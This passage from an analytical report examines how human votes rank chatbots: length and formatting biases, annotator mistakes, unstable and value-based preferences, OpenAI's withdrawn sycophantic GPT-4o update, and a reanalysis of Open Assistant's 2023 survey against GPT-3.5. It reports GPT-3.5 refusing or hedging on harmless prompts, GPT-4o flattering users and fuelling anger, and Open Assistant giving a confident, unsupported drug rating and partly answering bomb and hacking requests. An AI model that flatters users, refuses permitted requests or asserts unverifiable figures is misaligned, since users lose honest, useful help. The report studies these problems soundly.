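Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that confidence raised the scores. In a separate experiment on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues measured how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A model could therefore raise its preference scores by attempting more requests, even while making more mistakes.

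Training on such scores may worsen the problem. Llama 2, the only model in the experiment trained with full RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence, because the models also differed in other ways.

### Length and formatting in public rankings

Style still affects votes between recent models. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other answer won only 20% of comparisons, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate the wait with more careful thought. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes in which people picked a winner.

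Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so these figures don't measure the effect of length alone. Several rankings try to separate the two by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γd)))

Here d is the difference in a style feature, and γ is the strength of that feature's effect, which the evaluator estimates from all the votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which corresponds to a total difference of about 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of this, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

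Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced this adjustment to Arena's ranking in August 2024 in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They measured length differences relative to the combined length of the two answers, so that 20 tokens against 40 counted as a much larger difference than 500 against 520. They also adjusted for headings, bold text and lists, but length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. According to *Chatbot Arena* by LLM Reference, an independent tracker, Arena's default text ranking still used style control in October 2026.

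*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the most detailed recent study, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. In its fullest analysis, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. If the answers were otherwise evenly matched, this would raise the win rate from 50% to about 53%. The same increase in vocabulary variety raised the odds by 16.8%, for a win rate of about 54%.

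These effects are small in a single comparison, but they can change a model's rank because some models use the same style in almost every answer. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one version of Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted and unadjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured capability better. They recommend publishing both. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational, so it can't rule out hidden factors that make answers both longer and better.

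It is also unclear whether style should count at all. If headings and bold text help a reader find a step in a recipe, they make the answer more useful, and adjusting for them removes part of what the reader wanted. But they only distract a voter who never reads the recipe. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French site's data, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully and that the effect of style is hard to separate from genuine preference. The advantage for varied vocabulary is harder to attribute to skimming, because readers can't see it at a glance as they can bold text.

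Developers also have an incentive to optimise their models for voters. In April 2025, Arena disclosed that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted on Willison's blog, 2025). The quoted statement includes no details of what the customisation changed.

The way a site asks for votes can also bias them. From March 2026, Arena turned 10% of its chats with a single model into comparisons between two. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to its formula, much as it does for style. On Compar:IA, by contrast, the first model won 49.94% of the decisive votes, so position had no detectable effect.

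### What clearer instructions can settle

Some of this disagreement seems to come from incomplete instructions. The evaluator can tell annotators how long an answer should be, how much the reader knows, which layout to prefer and whether to reward a request for clarification. Such rules could settle many disputes over length, format and complexity.

Clear instructions would do less to settle disagreements about taste, because no general rule can determine which of two nonsense poems about beans a particular person should enjoy. They also can't reveal what a user meant by an underspecified prompt. The evaluator could tell annotators to accept any reasonable interpretation, but finding the right one requires more context or a vote from that user. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, taste or underspecification contributed to 20–34% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 22–44% of those in HelpSteer2.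 The ranges allow for pairs that had both causes. Clear instructions might therefore settle most of the disputes, if annotators could follow them.

Hosking and colleagues' experiment shows why that condition matters. They told crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google and to judge accuracy separately from relevance. The workers still missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found. They also rated an answer's facts as less accurate when it had been written for a different prompt, even though being off-topic doesn't make a statement false. Time was probably part of the problem. Workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay across all the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for a list of possible errors.

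In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify every preference, and the longer answer won only 51.05% of comparisons. However, the winning and losing answers differed by a median of only 3 tokens, so annotators might have shown no preference for longer answers even without the criteria.

Instructions can also change what the overall score measures. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had just checked a list of errors, and from others who used whatever criteria they thought important. The first group's scores followed the listed errors more closely. Telling annotators to prefer short answers might make them agree about the necklace question, but the evaluator would not learn how many users wanted the longer answer.

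## How annotators' knowledge, habits and values affect their choices

Clear instructions can't help annotators who are too tired to follow them, know too little to check an answer, or have no preference to report. Annotators without these problems may still disagree because they want different things from a chatbot. Evaluators need to know the cause of a disagreement because each calls for a different response. Better working conditions reduce mistakes, and better questions can make preferences more stable, though neither will change annotators' values.

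### Mistakes

Some tasks, such as counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, have one right answer, and an annotator who gives a different one has made a mistake. Kraus and Kroll place such tasks at one end of a scale. At the other end are tasks such as identifying sexist language, where annotators have to draw on their own experiences and beliefs. Image classification falls in between, because instructions can define the categories well but some pictures are still ambiguous. Comparing two chatbot answers can involve the whole scale, because the annotator may have to check a date, decide whether a paragraph is on topic and judge whether a joke is offensive.

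Kraus and Kroll warn that long or complex tasks cause errors through fatigue, and recommend practice rounds and working in short blocks. Safety evaluation often requires longer work. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to judge 350 chatbot conversations each, with 16 safety questions per conversation. The median time was two minutes per conversation, or nearly 12 hours for the whole set. The researchers looked for raters who often took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time, or who gave every conversation the same label. They removed 19 people, about 15% of the pool.

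A related analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), combined these 350 conversations with 990 others and also flagged raters who disagreed with everyone else unusually often. This filter is riskier because it can catch careful raters with unusual views as well as careless ones. The team inspected each flagged person's answers by hand before removing anyone, which lowers the risk of deleting the differences they wanted to study.

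Lack of knowledge is harder to detect than haste, because an annotator who lacks knowledge may still work carefully. For each of the 350 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues also had a label from a trust and safety expert, which five other experts verified. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%.

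Each majority rests on more than 100 votes, so random error can't easily explain such a one-sided gap. The crowd may have missed dangers that the experts recognised. But these experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied a stricter policy. If raters changed their verdicts after reading the experts' written reasons, that would suggest they had lacked a fact rather than rejected the policy.

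### Preferences formed on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often have no preference until someone asks for one, and that developers should check whether votes reflect preferences before deciding how to combine the votes.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers that were close to random. Psychologists later found that people may choose A over B but rate B higher on a scale, and that they respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. One interpretation is that people often construct a preference from whatever comes to mind when asked.

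Ghafouri and colleagues therefore sort votes by how much information they carry about what the annotator values:

- A vote carries a **strong signal** if it reflects a preference that holds over time and under different wordings. Developers can train on such votes, and should preserve the disagreements among them.
- It carries a **partial signal** if the annotator weighed real considerations but might weigh them differently tomorrow. One person scored the same neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
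- The signal is **absent** if there was no preference to report, or if the annotator didn't read the answer. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a reply that merely repeated the user's words a 47 on one occasion and a 1 on the other.

Unstable votes can still be useful. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, which a statistical model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for votes with a partial signal, but they argue that the same 75% could come from someone who reacts to the wording or order of the answers, and a language model shouldn't learn to exploit those reactions.

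Ghafouri and colleagues draw their first evidence from PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings presented in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges on a scale of 1 to 100. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine. The pooled 20% is the safer figure, because PRISM has 1,500 participants and therefore less than one pair per person on average. Someone with a single pair can only be inconsistent on 0% or 100% of their pairs.

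In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, answer and model were the same. The researchers judged that 25 showed no preference, 14 a preference formed on the spot, four a failure to read or understand the task, and one a real but unsettled view. These proportions don't show how common each type is among ordinary votes, because every case was included for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' view that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. PRISM participants scored opening answers side by side, up to four at a time, so the reply to "Hello" may have scored lower when it appeared beside a warmer one.

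In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered the same in substance. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. The average ratings were 80 for the first version and 65 for the second. But the second version mentioned maximising power output and could pass for an engineering question, so some annotators may have seen a real difference.

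Inconsistent annotators also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent annotators were not necessarily right, because someone who rates almost everything at 95 has little room to contradict themselves. The scale itself may therefore produce part of the link between consistency and higher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering votes this way leads to better reward models.

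Carelessness doesn't seem to explain every inconsistency, since even people who passed attention checks were inconsistent. Demographic, political and psychological traits didn't predict who would be inconsistent, so simply screening for those traits at recruitment wouldn't solve the problem.

### Settled differences of value

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to find out how much the choice of annotators matters. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples that roughly matched the British and American populations by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held up to six conversations with models drawn from a pool of 21: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message,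 and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers did not define a good answer, and they told the models to keep to 50 words so that length would not dominate the ratings.

In the opening survey, people largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. On average, they rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They were divided over whether alignment with values mattered, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

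The ranking of models depended on where participants lived. Mistral 7B placed seven positions higher among participants in Africa than overall, Llama 7B seven lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 four lower in the United States. The ranking also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also ranked the top ten models in quite different orders.

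People from different groups may also ask about different things. To check this, Kirk and colleagues looked at participants who had typed the same question, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked "Does God exist?" Individual differences in ratings persisted even when the question was the same.

When the most popular model among American participants appeared beside three others drawn at random, people rated it highest 45% of the time. This is well above the roughly 25% expected if all models were equally popular, but people still preferred another model more often than not. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy a whole population. Unstable ratings probably account for some of the other 55%, since PRISM participants often contradicted themselves on repeated exchanges.

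The choice of annotators also affected who benefited. When only American men picked the model, people who were not men tended to get one they liked less. Letting 100 White Americans pick gave the population as a whole a slightly better average result than letting a representative sample of 100 Americans pick, but it left non-White Americans worse off.

### How much demographic groups explain

The DICES data allow a more precise comparison of groups because every rater judged the same conversations. In one, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called the conversation unsafe. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence in the United States made Black raters more sensitive to it.

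The percentages correspond to 9 of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters. The difference is large, but the researchers chose this conversation to illustrate a large difference, and raters within each group also often disagreed. Two White raters picked at random would disagree about whether the conversation was unsafe 48% of the time, two Black raters 44%, and a White and a Black rater 55%. Race accounts for about 11% of the variation in these 48 votes, and the rest is within the two groups.

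Across all 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues estimated the group differences with a model of roughly this form:

rating = α + a_i + c_j + βx_i + error

Here α is a common baseline, a_i is how strict rater i is in general, c_j is how unsafe conversation j seems to raters in general, and βx_i is the effect of the rater's demographic traits. Race and gender had no clear effect on their own, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so.

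The identities of the rater and the conversation alone explained 58.8% of the variation by the team's measure. Adding demographic traits and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The small increase doesn't show that demographics are unimportant, because the term for each rater's strictness already accounted for any stable difference between groups.

A better test is how much accounting for demographics reduces the differences between raters. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) applied this test to several sets of safety ratings. Demographic traits improved the predictions in all but two sets, but accounting for them reduced the variance in how strictly raters judge by only 5.25% on average.

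Annotators' opinions seem to predict their ratings better than their demographics do. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) describes an attempt to predict how toxic individual annotators would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. Once the predictor had a person's survey answers, demographic details added little. Kraus and Kroll expect disagreement over borderline religious speech to follow annotators' geography and demographics. These results support a weak version of that claim. A demographically balanced panel protects against gaps like the one over the lynching remark, but it may not include the range of views people hold.

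### Telling the causes apart

Evaluators can't tell from a single vote whether it comes from a mistake, a passing impulse or a firm conviction, so they have to collect more than one judgement from each person. The table sets out what they could expect to see.

| Test | Mistake | Preference formed on the spot | Settled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again later | Careless errors change; errors from ignorance may recur | Verdict often changes, especially with new wording or order | Verdict stays the same |
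| Compare with experts, or give annotators the missing facts | Verdict moves towards the experts' | No predictable change | Verdict stays the same, and experts may divide too |
| Ask for reasons | The reason is false or doesn't fit the answer | The reason changes with the verdict | The same reason recurs |
| Show other pairs that raise the same issue | No pattern, or errors confined to one subject | A weak pattern | The annotator takes the same side each time |

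Suppose three annotators compare ten pairs of answers to moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. In each pair, one answer takes a position and the other sets out both sides. Two weeks later, the annotators judge the same pairs again with the order of the answers reversed.

| Annotator | Chose the answer with a position, first time | Second time | Same verdict both times |
|---|---|---|---|
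| Ruth | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sam | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Leo | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Ruth and Sam want different things from a chatbot. They agree on only one of the ten pairs in the first round and none in the second, but each makes almost the same choices both times. Leo's totals are identical in both rounds, yet he repeats his choices on individual pairs less often than he would by choosing at random. If the evaluator takes a majority vote, Leo decides every pair on which Ruth and Sam differ, so the annotator with no detectable preference determines nine of the ten results in the first round and all ten in the second.

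Weak preferences are harder to identify than Leo's example suggests. A person who picks one kind of answer with probability p each time will repeat their verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.75 this is 62.5%, not far above the 50% expected from random choice. An evaluator would need about 60 repeated pairs for a 95% confidence interval around 62.5% to exclude 50%.

Having annotators repeat their ratings also can't reveal that two of them understand a word such as "helpful" differently, because each can apply their own meaning consistently. Asking them for reasons can reveal the difference. In DICES, raters give a reason whenever they call a conversation unsafe, because they do so by answering yes to a specific question about, for instance, bias or misinformation.

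People may make up reasons for their choices afterwards. In PRISM, the qualities that participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with those they later gave as reasons for choosing an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from error and poor task design in DICES, even with over 100 raters per conversation. No rater judged the same conversation twice, so the data don't show whether raters would give the same judgement again.

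### When people approve of an answer too quickly

People can sincerely and consistently prefer something they would not endorse on reflection. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

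Two kinds of evidence had favoured releasing the update. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared tasks before any customer sees it, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, and the results suggested that they liked it. OpenAI judges such tests by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product.

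The warning came from a few experienced staff who had talked with the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few testers' impressions, and it released the update.

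The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This explanation is plausible but rests on OpenAI's own early assessment. The company published no figures from the A/B test, and because it had combined several changes, it's unclear from its account how much the user ratings contributed.

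Repeating the comparison might not have exposed the problem, because someone who enjoys agreement may choose the agreeable answer every time. A demographically balanced panel might also have missed it if most people share that taste. An evaluator would learn more by asking the same users again after they had acted on the advice. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight and would block future launches over concerns like those its testers had raised, even when the A/B results looked good.

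## What the Open Assistant comparison with GPT-3.5 showed

In April 2023, the volunteer project Open Assistant compared its model with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and published the votes for each question. The two models almost tied overall, but voters often had a strong preference on individual questions. Open Assistant's model did best where GPT-3.5 had declined to do what the prompt asked.

### A chatbot built by volunteers

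Open Assistant was an attempt to build a free alternative to ChatGPT from conversations written by volunteers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann founded it, and work began in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The project closed in October 2023. Willison (2023) reports in *4th November 2023* that its members could no longer justify the work of running the servers and moderating the contributions, although other teams had used their data to train models.

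Volunteers wrote prompts, wrote replies in the role of the assistant, and ranked each other's replies. The project merged the rankings with a voting method, then trained several open language models to imitate the replies. The comparison used one of these models, Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion parameters. According to The Decoder, the models in this first release had not been trained with RLHF.

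The volunteers were unrepresentative of the public. Of the 270 who answered a survey announced on the project's Discord server (a group chat), 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. A few people also wrote a large share of the messages. Kilcher and colleagues concede that the dataset probably over-represents the values and interests of the most active contributors.

The project's unusual policy on refusals matters for the comparison. Its guidelines drew on the idea of informed consent. The assistant was supposed to warn people about dangerous activities rather than refuse whole categories of request, though it should still discourage and deny requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content. The project also asked volunteers not to write prompts that the assistant could only refuse, so the training data probably contained few refusals. The project deleted messages with phrases such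 as "as a large language model" because it suspected that volunteers had pasted them from ChatGPT, and this may have removed some refusals too.

### The survey

Kilcher and colleagues described the comparison in an appendix to the first version of their paper. They gave the same 22 prompts to Open Assistant and GPT-3.5 and collected one answer per prompt from each model. They hid the models' names, randomised the order of the answers, and recruited voters through the project's Discord server and social media. Voters chose the answer they preferred or declared a tie. The team received 348 submissions.

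Open Assistant won 48.3% of the votes in which people picked a winner, with a stated margin of ±1.28 percentage points, and GPT-3.5 won the rest. This was a remarkable result for a 12-billion-parameter model trained on volunteers' writing, and it featured prominently in the abstract. The Decoder reported that, according to a study with volunteers, the project's chatbots should come close to GPT-3.5.

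The text gives 7,042 comparisons, but the table of results adds up to 7,064. The difference is 22, or one vote per prompt, so one extra submission might explain it. If all 348 people had voted on every prompt, there would have been 7,656 comparisons, so about 8% of the possible votes are missing.

The table also lists only 20 of the 22 prompts. The missing ones asked whether it is better for a king to be feared or loved, and what a meme is and where the word comes from. The total row still includes their votes, so subtracting the listed rows from it gives the two prompts' combined result of 312 wins for GPT-3.5, 185 for Open Assistant and 161 ties. Without these two prompts, the overall win rate would be about 49%. The other discrepancies change it by no more than about a tenth of a point.

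### Strong preferences in both directions

The results for individual prompts rule out one possible explanation for a win rate close to 50%, that voters found most pairs of answers about equally good. The last column below, calculated from the win rates, gives the chance that two randomly chosen voters who both picked a winner picked the same one.

| Prompt | What GPT-3.5 did | Open Assistant's win rate | Chance that two voters agree |
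|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a painkiller from 1 to 10 | Hedged | 83.8% | 73% |
| Who would win a street fight | Refused | 72.9% | 60% |
| How to build a bomb | Refused | 71.8% | 60% |
| King and meme, combined | Answered | 37.2% | – |
| Haskell code | Answered | 11.2% | 80% |
| Time travel | Answered | 7.6% | 86% |

GPT-3.5 got about twelve times as many votes as Open Assistant on time travel, while Open Assistant got about five times as many as GPT-3.5 on the painkiller. In the Bradley–Terry model, these results correspond to score differences of 2.5 in GPT-3.5's favour and 1.6 in Open Assistant's. The overall difference is only 0.07.

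Several of Open Assistant's other answers contain mistakes that a careful reader could catch. One prompt requested a Python program that asks the user for data and displays it in a bar graph. Open Assistant's program used preset numbers, whereas GPT-3.5's asked for them. GPT-3.5 traced the word "barn" to the Old English for "barley house", but Open Assistant made up an older word meaning a wooden shelter. When asked why ships in science fiction need huge rockets, Open Assistant claimed that a ship's weight would slow it down over time, although a ship drifting in empty space keeps its speed.

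### Six requests that GPT-3.5 didn't fulfil

GPT-3.5 flatly refused four of the 22 requests. Two were dangerous: how to build a bomb, and how to use "ethical hacking" to obtain credit card and social security numbers from users of services such as Google or Apple. The other two, harmless by most standards, were about whether Joe Biden, then the US president, or the podcaster Joe Rogan would win a street fight, and about the ritual for summoning spirits.

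When asked about the painkiller, it gave no number and recommended consulting a healthcare professional. The sixth prompt told the model that it was now a regular human and asked it to introduce itself and talk about its daily life. GPT-3.5 replied that it was ChatGPT and had no daily life in the traditional sense.

Open Assistant attempted all six. It picked Biden because he was taller and more experienced, and it described summoning rituals in general terms, with offerings, chanting and candles. Its bomb answer began with warnings, then listed steps too general to follow. Its hacking answer gave a plan of attack and ended with a reminder that such work needs authorisation.

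Readers can use the published votes to recalculate the win rate without some or all of these prompts, but Kilcher and colleagues did not report these figures.

| Prompts removed | Prompts left | Open Assistant's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 48.4% |
| Bomb, painkiller, street fight | 19 | About 43.5% |
| The four flat refusals | 18 | 40.1% |
| All six | 16 | About 34% |

The first row is 48.4% rather than 48.3% because it uses the table's votes instead of the count in the text. If every prompt had equal weight, removing the first three would give

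(22 × 48.4 − 71.8 − 83.8 − 72.9)/19 = 836.3/19 = 44.0

The figure calculated directly from the votes is slightly lower, at 43.5%, because more people than average picked a winner on these three prompts, giving the prompts more weight.

The same reasoning shows how the six prompts affected the headline. They make up 27% of the prompts, but an estimated 30% of the votes in which someone picked a winner. To bring the overall rate from 34% up to 48.4%, Open Assistant must have won about 82% of those votes:

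0.30 × 82% + 0.70 × 34% = 24.6% + 23.8% = 48.4%

If f is the share of votes from prompts like these six, the expected win rate is 82f + 34(1 − f). The next table applies this formula to other mixes of prompts, assuming both groups' win rates stay the same.

| Share of votes from such prompts | Open Assistant's expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 34% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 48% |
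| 40% | 53% |
| 50% | 58% |

The models would tie if one third of the prompts were of this kind. A seventh such prompt in the survey would have produced a win rate of almost exactly 50%, and an eighth would have put Open Assistant ahead with about 51%. Whoever chose the prompts therefore largely decided which model won, probably without intending to.

The six prompts have something in common that a reader can identify from GPT-3.5's answers without looking at the votes. This matters because anyone can change a result by removing prompts after seeing the votes. Without the prompts about time travel and Haskell, for example, Open Assistant would have won about 52%, but those two prompts have only their results in common.

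However, the 34% figure covers only requests that GPT-3.5 carried out without refusing or hedging, so it is not an overall win rate. Estimating how often users would prefer Open Assistant in everyday use also requires knowing how often GPT-3.5 refused or hedged there. If it did so on 5% of requests, the formula would give 36%.

### Why the margin was too narrow

The stated margin of ±1.28 points matches the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval with about 5,860 votes:

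1.96 × √(0.483 × 0.517/5,860) = 0.0128

This suggests that Kilcher and colleagues left out the ties, which would then have been about 17% of the votes, and treated each remaining vote as independent evidence about the two models. But the votes covered only 22 pairs of answers. More voters would have measured opinion on those pairs more precisely, but would not have shown how the models would do on other prompts.

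To estimate how the models compare on requests in general, the prompts have to count as the sample. The win rates on the 20 listed prompts have a standard deviation of about 26 points. The 95% multiplier for a sample of 20 is 2.09 instead of 1.96, so the margin is

2.09 × 26/√20 ≈ 12 points

This is again a recalculation, not a figure from the paper. It means the survey results were compatible with anything from a clear win for GPT-3.5 to a clear win for Open Assistant. The claim that the two models were close was not wrong, but 22 prompts were far too few to establish it.

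When prompts vary this much, an evaluation needs many of them. A margin of ±5 points would require about 100 prompts, and a margin of ±1.28 points would require about 1,600, regardless of how many people voted on each. These figures assume that the prompts are a random sample of the requests the evaluator cares about. If someone picks prompts because they are amusing or provocative, the estimate can be wrong by more than its margin.

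Each model also gave only one answer per prompt. If GPT-3.5 had answered the street-fight question on a second attempt, one of Open Assistant's largest wins might have disappeared.

### How much the voters agreed

Across the listed prompts, two random voters who both picked a winner would have picked the same one about 63% of the time. This figure too is calculated from the published win rates, by averaging p² + (1 − p)² over the prompts, where p is one model's share of the votes that picked a winner.

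Chance agreement is about 50%, because each model won about half of the votes. Correcting the 63% agreement for chance gives (0.63 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.26. Differences between prompts therefore account for roughly a quarter of the variation in the votes, and the rest is disagreement among people comparing the same two answers.

The near tie therefore arose because most voters preferred different models on different prompts, and because a large minority disagreed with the majority on many prompts. On the bomb question, for example, 28% of those who picked a winner chose the refusal. Some of them may have thought that no chatbot should answer, and others may have found Open Assistant's answer useless.

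Anthropic's researchers also agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time, but the match is a coincidence, because the Open Assistant voters all judged the same few pairs, and some of those pairs were very unequal.

### The painkiller vote

Open Assistant's largest win among the prompts in the first table was on a question about Novalgin, a brand of the painkiller metamizole. The user asked for a rating from 1 to 10 of how well it relieves pain, "based on available statistics". Open Assistant gave it an 8 and added that studies had shown the drug to be effective, that its toxicity was low and that most people tolerated it well. It concluded that Novalgin was a safe and effective option.

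The answer named no study and gave no statistic besides the rating, so readers had no way to check the 8. It also contained no warning. Yet it won 83.8% of the votes in which people picked a winner. Most voters presumably could not judge whether the drug deserved an 8, and they may have taken a confident number as a sign of knowledge, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive answers.

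GPT-3.5's reply was also poor. The user had asked about statistics, but the reply began with a disclaimer about having no personal opinions, followed by a statement that pain relief varies with the person and the type of pain. It gave no numbers. A voter could have preferred Open Assistant's answer simply because it was the only one that did the task.

The project's guidelines would have made the choice harder. Volunteers who ranked replies had to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and penalise replies without adequate warnings. On medical questions, the assistant was supposed to describe the potential dangers, explain that a language model can be wrong and tell the user not to act without a professional's opinion. Open Assistant's answer did none of this. But the assistant was also not supposed to dodge questions, and GPT-3.5 had dodged this one.

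Another rule ranked replies that admit to not knowing the answer below correct replies but above incorrect ones. If GPT-3.5's hedge counts as such an admission, the right ranking depends on whether 8 out of 10 is accurate. Under the guidelines, volunteers who labelled a reply's quality were supposed to research its facts, and to skip the reply if they couldn't determine whether it was valid. Survey voters had no such instruction.

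### What the voters were asked

The survey recorded voters' "preference" and did not apply the accuracy and warning rules that volunteers had to follow when ranking replies. A vote for the more entertaining answer therefore counted as much as a vote for the more accurate one. Some people may have chosen the one-sentence Biden answer because it made them laugh.

A volunteer following the guidelines would probably have split the six prompts between the two models differently from the voters. The guidelines prohibited content that encourages violence or the violation of other people's rights, and text that breaks the law in Germany, the UK or the US. On a plain reading, the volunteer should have preferred GPT-3.5's refusals to explain bomb-making and the theft of personal data, but Open Assistant on the street fight and the summoning ritual, because nothing in the guidelines justified dodging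 those questions. Open Assistant also did slightly better on the role-play, although it introduced itself as a chatbot and then described attending classes at school "as a regular human".

Open Assistant won all three survey prompts that have published figures in the first table. The recalculated win rates, including the drop from 40.1% to 34%, imply that it also won nearly 90% of the decisive votes on the hacking, summoning and role-play prompts combined. Voters favored it for attempting the task, whether or not the project's own rules allowed the task.

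Kilcher and colleagues report that their trained models' answers were highly consistent with the guidelines. The bomb and hacking answers are hard to reconcile with that claim. They include warnings, as the informed-consent approach required, but it also called for the assistant to discourage and deny illegal requests.

### Who the voters were

The voters came largely from the project's community. Some had probably helped write the conversations used to train the model, so they were probably comparing GPT-3.5 with a model trained to imitate people like them. The demographic survey covered contributors rather than voters, so we can't tell from it how unusual the voters were, but both groups came from the same Discord server.

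Hiding the models' names didn't fully conceal which model wrote which answer. Both answers to the role-play prompt opened with an introduction that named the model, Open Assistant in one and ChatGPT in the other. GPT-3.5's answers to that prompt and three others (the painkiller, the summoning ritual and hacking) included the phrase "As an AI language model". Open Assistant volunteers had good reason to recognise this wording, because the project banned people who posted ChatGPT's answers as their own.

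However, deliberate loyalty can explain only a little of the result. On the time-travel question, Open Assistant got 7.6% of the votes in which people picked a winner, so at most 7.6% of those voters could have been backing it regardless of what it wrote. If the same share had done so on every prompt, Open Assistant's win rate among the other voters would still have been (48.3 − 7.6)/(100 − 7.6), or about 44%.

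This limit doesn't apply to people who favoured Open Assistant only when its answer was plausible, or who shared the tastes of the people who built it. Someone who joined a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT may well have already disliked ChatGPT's refusals. Such a person would have sincerely voted for Open Assistant on the six prompts, without needing to recognise which answers were its own.

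### Criticism at the time, and a defence

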